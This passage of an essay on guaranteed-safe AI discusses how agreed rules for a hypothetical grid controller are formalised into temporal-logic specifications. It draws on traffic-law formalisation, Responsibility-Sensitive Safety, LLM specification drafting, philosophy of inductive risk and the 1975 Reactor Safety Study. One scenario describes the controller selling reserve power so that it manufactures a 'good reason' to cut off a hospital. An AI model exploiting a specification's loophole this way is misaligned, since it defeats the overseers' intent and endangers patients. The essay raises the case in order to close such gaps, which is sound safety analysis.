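The traditional argument for combining preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that people satisfy these axioms or that their utilities are comparable. They also note that the theorem requires everyone to hold the same beliefs, but people who argue about a risk often disagree about how large it is.

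More fundamentally, the preferences people report may be poor evidence of what matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most of the people who label training data are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system that follows the majority will cause harm. Similarly, many grid customers might choose a loose limit because they have never heard of home ventilators.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the affected people negotiate standards suited to each system's role. Developers should be able to justify these standards to everyone on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. People's reasons would then count as well as numbers. A patient who objects that a limit endangers her life would have a much stronger case than someone who rejects it out of dislike for the company, whereas a veto rule treats both objections alike.

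The two approaches are closer than they seem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept vetoes as practical tools, along with extra weight for those most affected. Dong and colleagues do not try to maximise anyone's preferences, and suggest using their rules for disagreements that remain after people have deliberated.

Negotiation may still end without agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on standards more easily than on a ranking of every outcome, and that each group can run its own system if it barely affects outsiders. The patients and the poorer households share one grid, so separate systems would not help them. They might well agree that patients come first but still disagree about the acceptable-risk threshold.

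Another reply is that systems could follow standards that people would hypothetically agree on, but somebody would have to predict that agreement, perhaps with an AI model of each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how such a model could look accurate but be badly wrong. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' views still correctly predicts that 50% choose it overall. If that model were used to represent the patients in a negotiation over the grid, it would present the other side's views as theirs.

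## Translating agreed rules into formal specifications

Suppose the region's assembly agrees on another rule for the grid controller: "Essential services should not be cut off without good reason." A verifier cannot check this rule until somebody replaces "essential" and "good reason" with quantities in the world model. Engineers usually do this translation, or formalisation, and they have to answer questions that the assembly never discussed.

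### From a sentence to a formula

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides the work into codification, which gives a rule its logical form, and concretisation, which fixes what each term refers to. The form of the assembly's rule is simple: whenever the controller cuts off an essential service, there must be a good reason. Temporal logic can express "whenever" because it adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and a probabilistic version can also express how certain the outcome must be. Ammann wants specifications in ARIA's programme to take this probabilistic form. With time in minutes, one translation is:

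P<sub>≥0.9999</sub> [ G<sub>[0, 525,600]</sub> ⋀<sub>i∈E</sub> ( (c<sub>i</sub> ∧ G<sub>[0, 5]</sub> k<sub>i</sub>) ⇒ (d ∧ ¬a) ) ]

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", ⇒ means "if … then", and the large ⋀ means that the rule applies to every connection i in the set E. G means "at every moment in the interval".

| Symbol | Meaning | What the translator decided |
|---|---|---|
| E | 20 hospitals, 30 water pumping stations and the homes of 100 registered patients | Schools, traffic lights and phone masts are not essential |
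| c<sub>i</sub> | The controller switches off connection i | A power cut caused by a storm is not "cutting off" |
| G<sub>[0, 5]</sub> k<sub>i</sub> | The controller keeps i switched off for the next five minutes | Shorter cuts do not count |
| d | Unless demand falls, the world model gives at least a 20% chance of a regional blackout within 15 minutes | How likely and how close a danger must be |
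| a | Disconnecting only non-essential customers would bring that chance below 20% | Any number of ordinary homes must lose power first, and saving money is never a good reason |
| G<sub>[0, 525,600]</sub> | At every minute of the coming year | The period over which risk adds up |
| P<sub>≥0.9999</sub> | With probability at least 0.9999, whatever the world model allows | "Should not" means at most a 1 in 10,000 chance |

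The assembly made none of the decisions in the right-hand column. Even the order of the symbols matters, because putting P outside ⋀ applies the limit to the whole region rather than to each connection separately.

Because "cutting off" covers only what the controller does, the region would still need a separate limit on blackouts.

The definition of danger also makes a usual safety practice counterproductive. Dalrymple and colleagues advise modellers to err on the side of caution, but a world model that overstates the chance of a blackout makes d true more often, which gives the controller more "good reasons" to disconnect a hospital.

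### German traffic law in temporal logic

Researchers have done this translation most thoroughly for driving. For *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues collected rules from statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, rewrote them in precise ordinary language, defined the variables, and then wrote the formulas. The precise wording lets lawyers check the translation without reading formal logic.

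One of their rules, that a car may not brake abruptly without reason, closely resembles the assembly's. They count braking on an empty road as abrupt if the car slows by more than 2 metres per second every second (2 m/s²). A car behind another vehicle may brake up to 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle, or with any force if the gap is already unsafe. They classify braking beyond these limits as unnecessary. Since the formula includes only vehicles, this applies even to braking hard for a deer on an otherwise empty road.

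Exceptions go into the "if" part of a rule. For example, a car must keep a safe distance unless another vehicle has cut in during the last three seconds. To express this, Maierhofer and colleagues use the operator O, which means "at some time in the past".

In a test of the formulas on over 2,500 recorded vehicles, only 37% obeyed every rule checked. About 78% kept to the speed limits and 63% kept a safe distance, even though the formula assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, faster than a human's. A more realistic time would have required larger gaps, so even fewer drivers would have complied. The formulas may represent the law accurately, but people are used to roads where most drivers break it.

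*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers junctions. German law requires drivers to halt at a stop sign, and the paper defines this as stopping for three seconds within a metre of the line. About 90% of recorded vehicles complied, while others rolled through slowly or stopped slightly too late. A yes-or-no formula treats stopping ten centimetres late the same as driving straight through. Temporal logic can also measure how far a driver is from breaking a rule, as *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) explains, but somebody must then decide how large a violation must be to matter. The junction rules leave out pedestrians and cyclists, so a car could satisfy all of them and still hit a cyclist.

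### "Reasonable" braking and who is to blame

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, started from the legal duty of care instead of particular traffic rules. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turned it into a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee that nobody will ever hit it, so RSS aims to guarantee only that a self-driving car never causes an accident.

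For a car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d<sub>min</sub> = max{0, vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)},

where v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to α, and then brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking that the rear driver must expect from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

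Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, α = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². The rear car is 20 metres behind when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car cannot brake harder than 4 m/s² and has no room to swerve. It needs 35 metres to stop, while the front car needs only 12, so the gap is about 3 metres too short and they crash. RSS holds responsible whichever driver did not respond properly, and this depends on B:

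| Hardest braking to expect, B | Safe gap | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1.5 m | Front driver, for braking too hard |
| 5 m/s² | 16 m | Front driver, for braking too hard |
| 10 m/s² | 25 m | Rear driver, for following too closely |
| No limit | 35 m | Rear driver, for following too closely |

(The formula assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one, so the first row comes from a direct calculation.) With a low B, cars can drive close together, but a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² for a child in the road counts as braking too hard. A high B requires every driver to leave more space. The safe gap also depends on the response time ρ. If ρ were one second and B were 10 m/s², the gap would be 37 metres instead of 25.

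Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that these values balance safety against usefulness, and they want regulators to set them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the balance as "culturally sensitive" and suggests tuning the values to each society's expectations. Neither approach makes RSS law, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that its rules have no legal basis because they do not come from any national law.

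IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions about other road users that safety models for automated driving must include. IEEE (2022) promoted it as the only standard with "a framework for acceptable risk", but IEEE's presentation gives the limits as symbols without values. The working group states on IEEE's *WG* page that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Much of the judgment stays with companies, which can consult IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) for ways to choose the values.

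The standard covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to derive values from almost three hours of drone footage of a German university campus, using the most extreme behaviour they observed as the limit. For cars in front, this was braking at about 2 m/s², apparently because nobody made an emergency stop during filming. German regulation requires self-driving cars to allow for braking of up to 10 m/s². More footage can raise the observed maximum but not lower it, so under this method the braking that a car must allow for depends partly on the length of the recording.

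A value that everyone accepts may still be wrong for some conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that driving conditions vary enormously, and a car that can brake at 4 m/s² on a dry road may be unable to on ice. Engineers could assume ice everywhere, but traffic would then be very slow. They could also use probabilities, but the paper warns that this could remove much of the benefit of a proof.

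### Language models as translators

Language models can now do much of the drafting. An early example, *TR2MTL* (2024), translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, the version of temporal logic that Maierhofer and colleagues use. It suits traffic rules because it can express durations, such as three seconds at a stop sign, which simpler temporal logics cannot.

A fluent draft specification can still mean the wrong thing. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, or may want every number that appears more than once removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. Both readings are sensible, and a model cannot work out by logic alone which one the user meant. Lahiri therefore considers checking specifications the main bottleneck, since only the user can say whether one is right.

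Researchers can measure two kinds of error in a specification when they have examples of correct behaviour. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct examples, and complete if it rejects them when their answers are replaced with wrong ones. In one test, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an automated check found that an empty list would always satisfy it. The same checks found three specifications that the experts had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

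Specifications written by language models caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. That result and the GPT-4 test date from 2024, and current models would very likely do better. In a 2026 result that Lahiri cites, an AI system verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules of data-handling code. This is much more impressive, but it measures success at proving that code meets a specification, which is a different skill from writing down what somebody meant.

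None of these figures measures the error rate for rules like the assembly's. A programmer can supply the correct answer for a short list, but the assembly never agreed on what counts as a "good reason". People would have to judge enough cases to create an answer key before anyone could count a model's mistakes.

### Checking a formula with people who cannot read it

People can judge whether a power cut is acceptable without understanding temporal logic. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, relies on similar judgments about software. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and its participants were programmers, but assembly members could answer the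 same kind of question about the grid.

Organisers should show them events that the formula allows as well as events that it forbids. Three scenarios expose problems in the translation above:

- The danger passes after ten minutes, but the controller leaves a hospital disconnected for a week. The formula allows this because it requires a good reason only at the start.
- The controller sells the region's reserve power at noon and disconnects a hospital at six because there is no reserve. The formula allows this too, although the controller created its own good reason.
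- A hospital with full generators offers to leave the grid so that 20,000 homes can keep their heating. The formula forbids this, because disconnecting the homes would also prevent a blackout.

If members reject the week-long cut, the translator can add a second condition,

(k<sub>i</sub> ∧ ¬(d ∧ ¬a)) ⇒ F<sub>[0, 30]</sub> ¬k<sub>i</sub>,

where F means "at some time in the interval". The controller must then restore power within 30 minutes whenever it no longer has a good reason. For the sale, the translator can copy the exception for cars that cut in and add ¬O<sub>[0, 360]</sub> s to the definition of a good reason, where s means that the controller sells reserve power. After a sale, the controller could not disconnect a hospital for six hours, even to prevent a blackout. Combined with a strict limit on blackouts, this gives it a strong reason to keep the reserve. But a sale at 11:59 would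 escape the rule, so members would also have to consider how far back the controller's responsibility goes.

Checking simple scenarios can reveal mistakes even in published formulas. In Maierhofer and colleagues' definition of unnecessary braking, the printed formula has "if the car is slowing down, then" where it should have "the car is slowing down and". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the printed formula counts a car that is speeding up as braking unnecessarily. Their software must have used the intended meaning, because 95% of the recorded vehicles passed. Any driver would have spotted the mistake if shown how the formula classifies an accelerating car.

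Another check is back-translation, in which someone who has not seen the original sentence translates the formula back into ordinary language. Members would then read that the controller may disconnect a hospital when there is a 20% chance of a blackout, and could ask where the 20% came from. This works only if the back-translation keeps every number. A language model might instead write "essential services lose power only in emergencies", which sounds like the original rule but hides every choice the translator made. A model that translated in both directions could also make the same mistake twice.

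Finally, the organisers can take the revised rule back to the assembly. Ammann wants tools that help auditors by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but members will have time to judge only a few dozen cases. The most useful cases are those where two plausible translations disagree and somebody could get hurt. Once members have decided them, engineers can keep the verdicts as tests for every later version of the formula. Passing those tests would not prove that the formula matches what the assembly meant, since members might have objected to a case they never saw. If members split six to four over the hospital with generators, they disagree about the rule itself, so the translator should not settle it.

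### Leaving some words open

An alternative is to formalise only part of the sentence. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes specifications for AI agents that combine logic with terms defined in ordinary language or learned by a neural network. For the grid, the "whenever" and the time limits could remain exact, while the definition of a good reason could come from a model trained on the assembly's verdicts. That model might flag the noon sale even if nobody had written a rule about it.

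The proof would then show only that the controller never disconnects an essential service without the model's approval. Suppose the controller proposes 200 unjustified cuts a year, and the model approves 1 in 1,000 of them. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one unjustified cut in a year is about 18%. To meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, the model could approve at most about 1 in 2 million.

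The assembly could also rely on precedents, as courts do. A panel would review each power cut to an essential service, publish its verdict and reasons, and treat similar cuts the same way in future. German traffic law developed partly in this way, which is why Maierhofer and colleagues needed court decisions as well as statutes. Precedents let people settle the meaning of "good reason" gradually, by judging real events. But the panel would rule on a new kind of cut only after it had happened, when it might already have harmed a patient. If a verifier has to apply precedents in advance, somebody must also define when two power cuts are similar, which is again a problem of translating rules into formal specifications.

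Under Cullen O'Keefe's law-following AI proposal, the controller would refuse illegal actions. Laws have more legitimacy than one engineer's definition of "essential", and courts already interpret them. But much of the law uses words such as "reasonable", so the controller would have to predict what a court would decide, and could be wrong. Refusing also works less well for a grid controller than for an assistant asked to commit fraud, because the controller might break the law whether it disconnects a hospital or lets the region black out. Some researchers have used deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, to represent laws that a driver may break with a justification. A grid controller would need something similar, and somebody would again have to write down which justifications count.

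## Whether the technical form hides or exposes the judgments

Once a controller satisfies the formula, the energy company can announce that it is "verified safe". Nobody could tell from those words that the formula counts a 20% chance of a blackout as a good reason to disconnect a hospital, or who chose 20%. Critics of technical risk assessment have warned for decades that calculations make disputed choices look like findings. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI reply that a written specification lets outsiders see the choices and challenge them.

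### The value judgment in "verified"

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a machine is stamping belt buckles correctly. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

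A proof has almost no inductive risk, because it either follows from its premises or does not. But engineers still have to decide whether the grid model is good enough to be a premise. The 30,000 error-free hourly tests described earlier would give them 95% confidence in its error rate. For 99% confidence they would need about 46,000, or nearly two more years of testing. The extra testing may save patients from a faulty controller if the model is bad, but if the model is good, it leaves the region with human operators for longer, and they may cause more blackouts. Engineers cannot determine which mistake is worse from statistics alone, so stopping at 95% and calling the model validated is a value judgment.

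Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and leave decisions to people who know what is at stake. A doctor vaccinating a child against polio needs to be surer that the vaccine contains no active virus than a vet vaccinating a monkey does, so no single verdict on the vaccine suits both. The same division is possible in guaranteed-safe AI, where a verifier can report a bound and a regulator can decide whether it is low enough.

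Rudner anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted that figure, and the evidence for it could also be misleading. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 95% confident is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. That may be true of a person's beliefs, but a verifier requires a specific number in a specific model, and somebody has to decide when to stop checking that number.

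Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) applies the argument to judgments that scientists make before they have any probability to report. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and their tumour counts differed. Counting borderline cases as tumours risks needless regulation, while ignoring them risks leaving people exposed to a poison. Somebody who reads only the final cancer estimate cannot tell how the pathologists classified these cases. People who label training data for a network that recognises injuries face the same choice with every borderline case.

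### Whose terms

In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that when the evidence is uncertain, risk assessors tend to prefer missing a real danger to raising a false alarm, because scientists are trained not to claim an effect without strong evidence. This habit suits a laboratory, but in risk assessment it leaves the public exposed to the dangers that assessors miss. She thought assessors should risk a false alarm instead when a technology could do serious harm.

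Sheila Jasanoff argues in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that formal methods of prediction concentrate on what analysts already know how to measure. As a result, people whose objections do not fit the analysts' terms struggle to get a hearing. A patient may accept every probability in the grid model and still object to a machine having the power to switch off her ventilator, but the model has no term for that objection.

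In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described several related mistakes, including ignoring how people change their behaviour in response to a new system. For example, a hospital might neglect its generators because the grid controller is "verified", making the rare power cuts deadlier. The proof would still be valid, because the world model never included the hospital's maintenance budget.

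Another mistake is to assume that the solution must be a technology. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the first collective decision should be whether to use AI for the purpose at all. A safety specification presupposes that the answer is yes. The region could buy backup batteries for its 100 patients and keep its human operators, but nobody would learn of that option from the controller's specification.

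Roel Dobbe, Thomas Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that "safe" is a vague term that mathematics alone cannot make precise. They want developers to create channels for affected people to object, and they treat deliberation as both a goal of AI safety and a means to it. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a similar case in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the editorial for the political side of AI safety and say that their own paper is mainly about the technical side. That limit is reasonable for a paper, but whoever writes the specification for a grid controller also has to decide which customers lose power first.

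### The argument for democratic oversight

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI makes democratic oversight easier. They expect AI to affect most areas of life, so they want as many people as possible to have a say in how developers use it. That isn't possible if companies specify, train and evaluate their systems by opaque or secret procedures. In other safety-critical industries, a developer must state every assumption behind the claim that a system meets its risk threshold, so regulators and the public can challenge any they find unacceptable.

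A critic can read the grid formula's list of essential services and see who is missing. If a chatbot was trained on thousands of people's ratings and the raters cared little about patients at home, she could discover this only by testing the chatbot and guessing at the cause.

The critics' charge that the judgments are hidden also applies to the alternatives. An operator who decides by instinct which district to disconnect is also making a judgment about harm, and may leave no record of it. So the question is whether writing a judgment down makes it easier to challenge.

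Written specifications can also help parties who distrust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which have worked partly because each side could check what the other was doing. Two rival companies could read the same specification and check a proof against it without trusting each other's intentions.

The most direct answer to whose terms define safety comes from Ammann, whose 2026 standard for ARIA is what affected publics would endorse on reflection. She also asks whether institutions can adopt such powerful tools without people losing the means they now have to hold those institutions accountable. This is much closer to the critics' position than the 2024 paper was. But "on reflection" could itself hide a judgment. A company could dismiss the patients' actual answers by claiming that they would accept its limit if they thought harder, and nobody could prove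 the claim wrong.

### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

Both sides can find support in the history of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first attempt to calculate the full risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, which preceded the NRC, began the study in 1972 to help it advise Congress on the law limiting the industry's liability for accidents. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of $4 million. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a commission official, Hanauer, had asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

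Rasmussen's team used event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to its possible causes. They combined the results with data on weather and population. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or once in 200 years across the 100 reactors expected by 1980. They put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year for all 100 reactors together.

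The executive summary compared these figures with more familiar risks. It gave a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for car accidents and 1 in 2 million for lightning. It rated a reactor accident with 1,000 deaths as about as likely as a meteorite hitting a populated area. Rasmussen's team wrote that they made no judgment on whether the risk was acceptable. But the press release described the risk as "very low", and a reader who learns that lightning is 2,500 times more likely to kill them than a reactor accident is likely to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

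The comparison depended on which deaths were counted. According to a footnote, the charts included only people who would die soon after an accident, because comparable data on later deaths did not exist for other kinds of accident. The team estimated that an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in a million per reactor would kill fewer than ten people early on but cause about 170 extra cancers a year. If that rate lasted thirty years, the charts would leave out about 5,000 cancers.

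### What the Lewis review found

The summary worried Morris Udall, who chaired a committee in the House of Representatives, and his letters led the NRC to appoint seven reviewers in 1977. They included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain, however, that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Several of the weaknesses they found had begun as ordinary modelling choices:

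- The team assumed that hospitals across the country would give radiation victims careful supportive treatment. With minimal treatment, about three times as many people would die early. The reviewers thought careful treatment likely, but nobody had shown that hospitals could provide it or had planned for it well.
- The team assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever a population's existing cancer rate. If it multiplies the existing rate instead, the estimate rises by a factor of between 1.5 and 4. The evidence could not settle which was right.
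- The team treated fires as a minor risk, although a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several safety systems in March 1975. In analysing that fire, they assumed that the last four relief valves could have failed at any time, when in fact their shared air supply had run out. The reviewers pointed out that by the same formula, a car that goes 250 miles on one tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

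Critics had also asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's charts "early fatalities". The team did not, which Lewis and colleagues called egregious. They also found the summary's tone soothing and thought the NRC should not have published it as part of the study.

They also praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. It had exposed a check valve problem that was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and engineers had since dealt with it. The study was also the first to calculate later cancers systematically, although its summary gave them little prominence.

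In January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It kept the method, particularly for comparing one kind of accident or design with another. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers, more simply, that the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the report.

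The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, starting with a small loss of coolant that operators made worse. An NRC history notes that the study had identified small leaks and operator error as important risks, and that the accident revived interest in the study's method. The reviewers had complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the finding about these risks.

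Not everyone thought the study had played down the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were 13 times too narrow.

### What the numbers exposed and concealed

Putting the risk into numbers gave critics something definite to attack. One company's reviewers counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found that 34 remained in the final version. Nobody could have made such a list if the commission had merely declared reactors safe, which supports the argument for written specifications.

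But the review that discredited the report's summary came three years after the final report, and only after pressure from Congress. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and Lewis and colleagues found it very hard to follow a calculation from beginning to end. They also noted that many of the people competent to check it worked for the reactor industry and "surely" felt some inhibitions about doing so. A specification for an AI system could have the same problem, since AI companies employ many of the people best able to criticise it. AI tools may make checking easier, but a critic who relies on the developer's own model to find mistakes in the specification gains little independence.

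The shortest and most widely read part of the study was also the most misleading. It left the public believing that reactors were about as dangerous as meteorites, while engineers who worked through the fault trees learned which valves to fix. A company could similarly publish an excellent specification and still mislead nearly everyone with the label "verified safe", which is even shorter.

### Which choices are easiest to find

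Publishing a guaranteed-safe design would reveal some of its value judgments much more clearly than others:

| Choice | Where it appears | How a critic could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | As a number in the specification | Read it, and check the unit |
| Price implied by a hard constraint | Nowhere directly, but it follows from the limit | Work out what meeting a stricter limit would cost |
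| Default utility | In a function that covers many situations | Try particular cases |
| Learned concept | In training labels and a network's parameters | Test cases unlike the training data |
| Variable missing from the world model | Nowhere in the design | Know something the modellers did not |
| Who was consulted | In records of the process, if anyone kept them | Ask people who were left out |

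Because the threshold is easy to see, it can attract more attention than it deserves. An assembly that halves the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 improves the protection of hospitals but does nothing for patients at home if the specification leaves them out.

The default utility, the level of wellbeing treated as normal, can do more damage and go unnoticed. Suppose engineers set it for each district from past records. If a poor district has often lost power for two hours, its default would be lower than a rich district's, and a two-hour cut might count as harm only in the rich district. The formula would be the same for both, so a critic would have to compare the two districts to see the difference.

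How easily a critic can find a missing variable depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they could provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read, so there may be no list of its variables. At level 3, human experts audit a causal model. They can see every variable in it, but they may all fail to notice that the same variable is missing.

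The Reactor Safety Study similarly put its 1 in 20,000 figure in the summary, where anyone could find it, but put the exclusion of later deaths in a footnote and the response to medical treatment in an appendix. It barely covered fires as a cause of accidents, and readers had to know already that fires could cause them to notice the gap.

### Published assumptions and alternative specifications

Publishing every assumption helps little if the important one is far from the claim that depends on it, as the footnote on early deaths shows. In 1979 the NRC therefore ordered its staff to send out the study only with the Lewis review and the policy statement attached. It also required anyone comparing reactors with other risks to show how uncertain the estimates were. An AI regulator could similarly bar companies from calling a grid controller "verified" unless they state the threshold, the chance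 that the world model is wrong, and the main harms the proof does not cover.

Ammann also wants tools that let people trace where particular choices came from. For example, a record of changes might show that an engineer raised the "good reason" threshold from 10% to 20% the day after a controller failed, which the final specification alone would not show.

Another remedy is to use several specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this because an adequate specification is so hard to write, and Shrader-Frechette recommended that people with different values prepare competing risk assessments. In the earlier example of a power failure, standing by passed when the reference action was doing nothing and failed when it was human practice. A company that published both results would show clearly that the verdict depends on the choice of reference action. Publishing only an average would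 hide that choice in the weights again.

Alternative specifications help only if the people writing them overlook different things. If five teams of grid engineers all forget patients at home, their specifications may agree perfectly, and the agreement will look like strong evidence of safety. The region would learn more from one specification written with those patients.

### Sensitivity analysis

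In a sensitivity analysis, engineers change an assumption and see how much the result changes. Suppose a hospital has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a long power cut each year, and its generator fails to start 1 time in 50. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 500,000 per year. But a storm that damages power lines may also flood the generator. If the generator fails in half of all long cuts, the chance is 25 times as high, at 1 in 20,000. Lewis and colleagues criticised the Reactor Safety Study for handling this kind of shared cause badly.

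Changing several assumptions together may make a large difference even when changing any one of them makes little. With 20 assumptions that each have two plausible values, there are over a million combinations, and a slow verifier could check only a sample. Somebody also has to decide which values are plausible. A short list of the assumptions that can turn a pass into a fail would be most useful to the people affected, since those are the ones worth arguing about.

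A sensitivity analysis can vary only what the model includes. If the grid model has no variable for home ventilators, engineers can change every number in it and never discover that a patient might die.

### Rights of appeal

An appeal can reveal what the modellers left out, because the person who brings it may know something they did not. A ventilator patient, for example, can tell a regulator that her battery lasts only 40 minutes. For her appeal to matter, the regulator must be able to order a change to the specification and a new proof, and to restrict the controller in the meantime. She would probably also need an independent expert, paid for by someone else, to identify which part of the specification puts her at risk.

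Appeals can also cause problems. If the controller is safer than the operators it replaced, suspending it during every appeal could kill people. Lewis and colleagues also warned that useful criticism of reactor safety had been lost among the many comments, a term that by then could mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". They wanted regulators to separate technical review from social commentary.

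That separation would make appeals manageable, but it could exclude the people who most need them. The request to relabel the charts "early fatalities" was both a technical correction and an objection to leaving out people who would die of cancer years later. A regulator could instead sort appeals by whether they identify a person, a harm or a situation that the specification handles wrongly. The ventilator patient would pass this test without technical training.

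Some people will never appeal, because they do not know that a controller made the decision that hurt them. Approvals that expire would help. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. They propose this to make the guarantees more reliable, but a regulator could also use each renewal to look for people the specification had missed, for example by checking hospital records for patients admitted after power cuts. The regulator could also ask whether the region still wants an AI controller, since verification cannot settle that.
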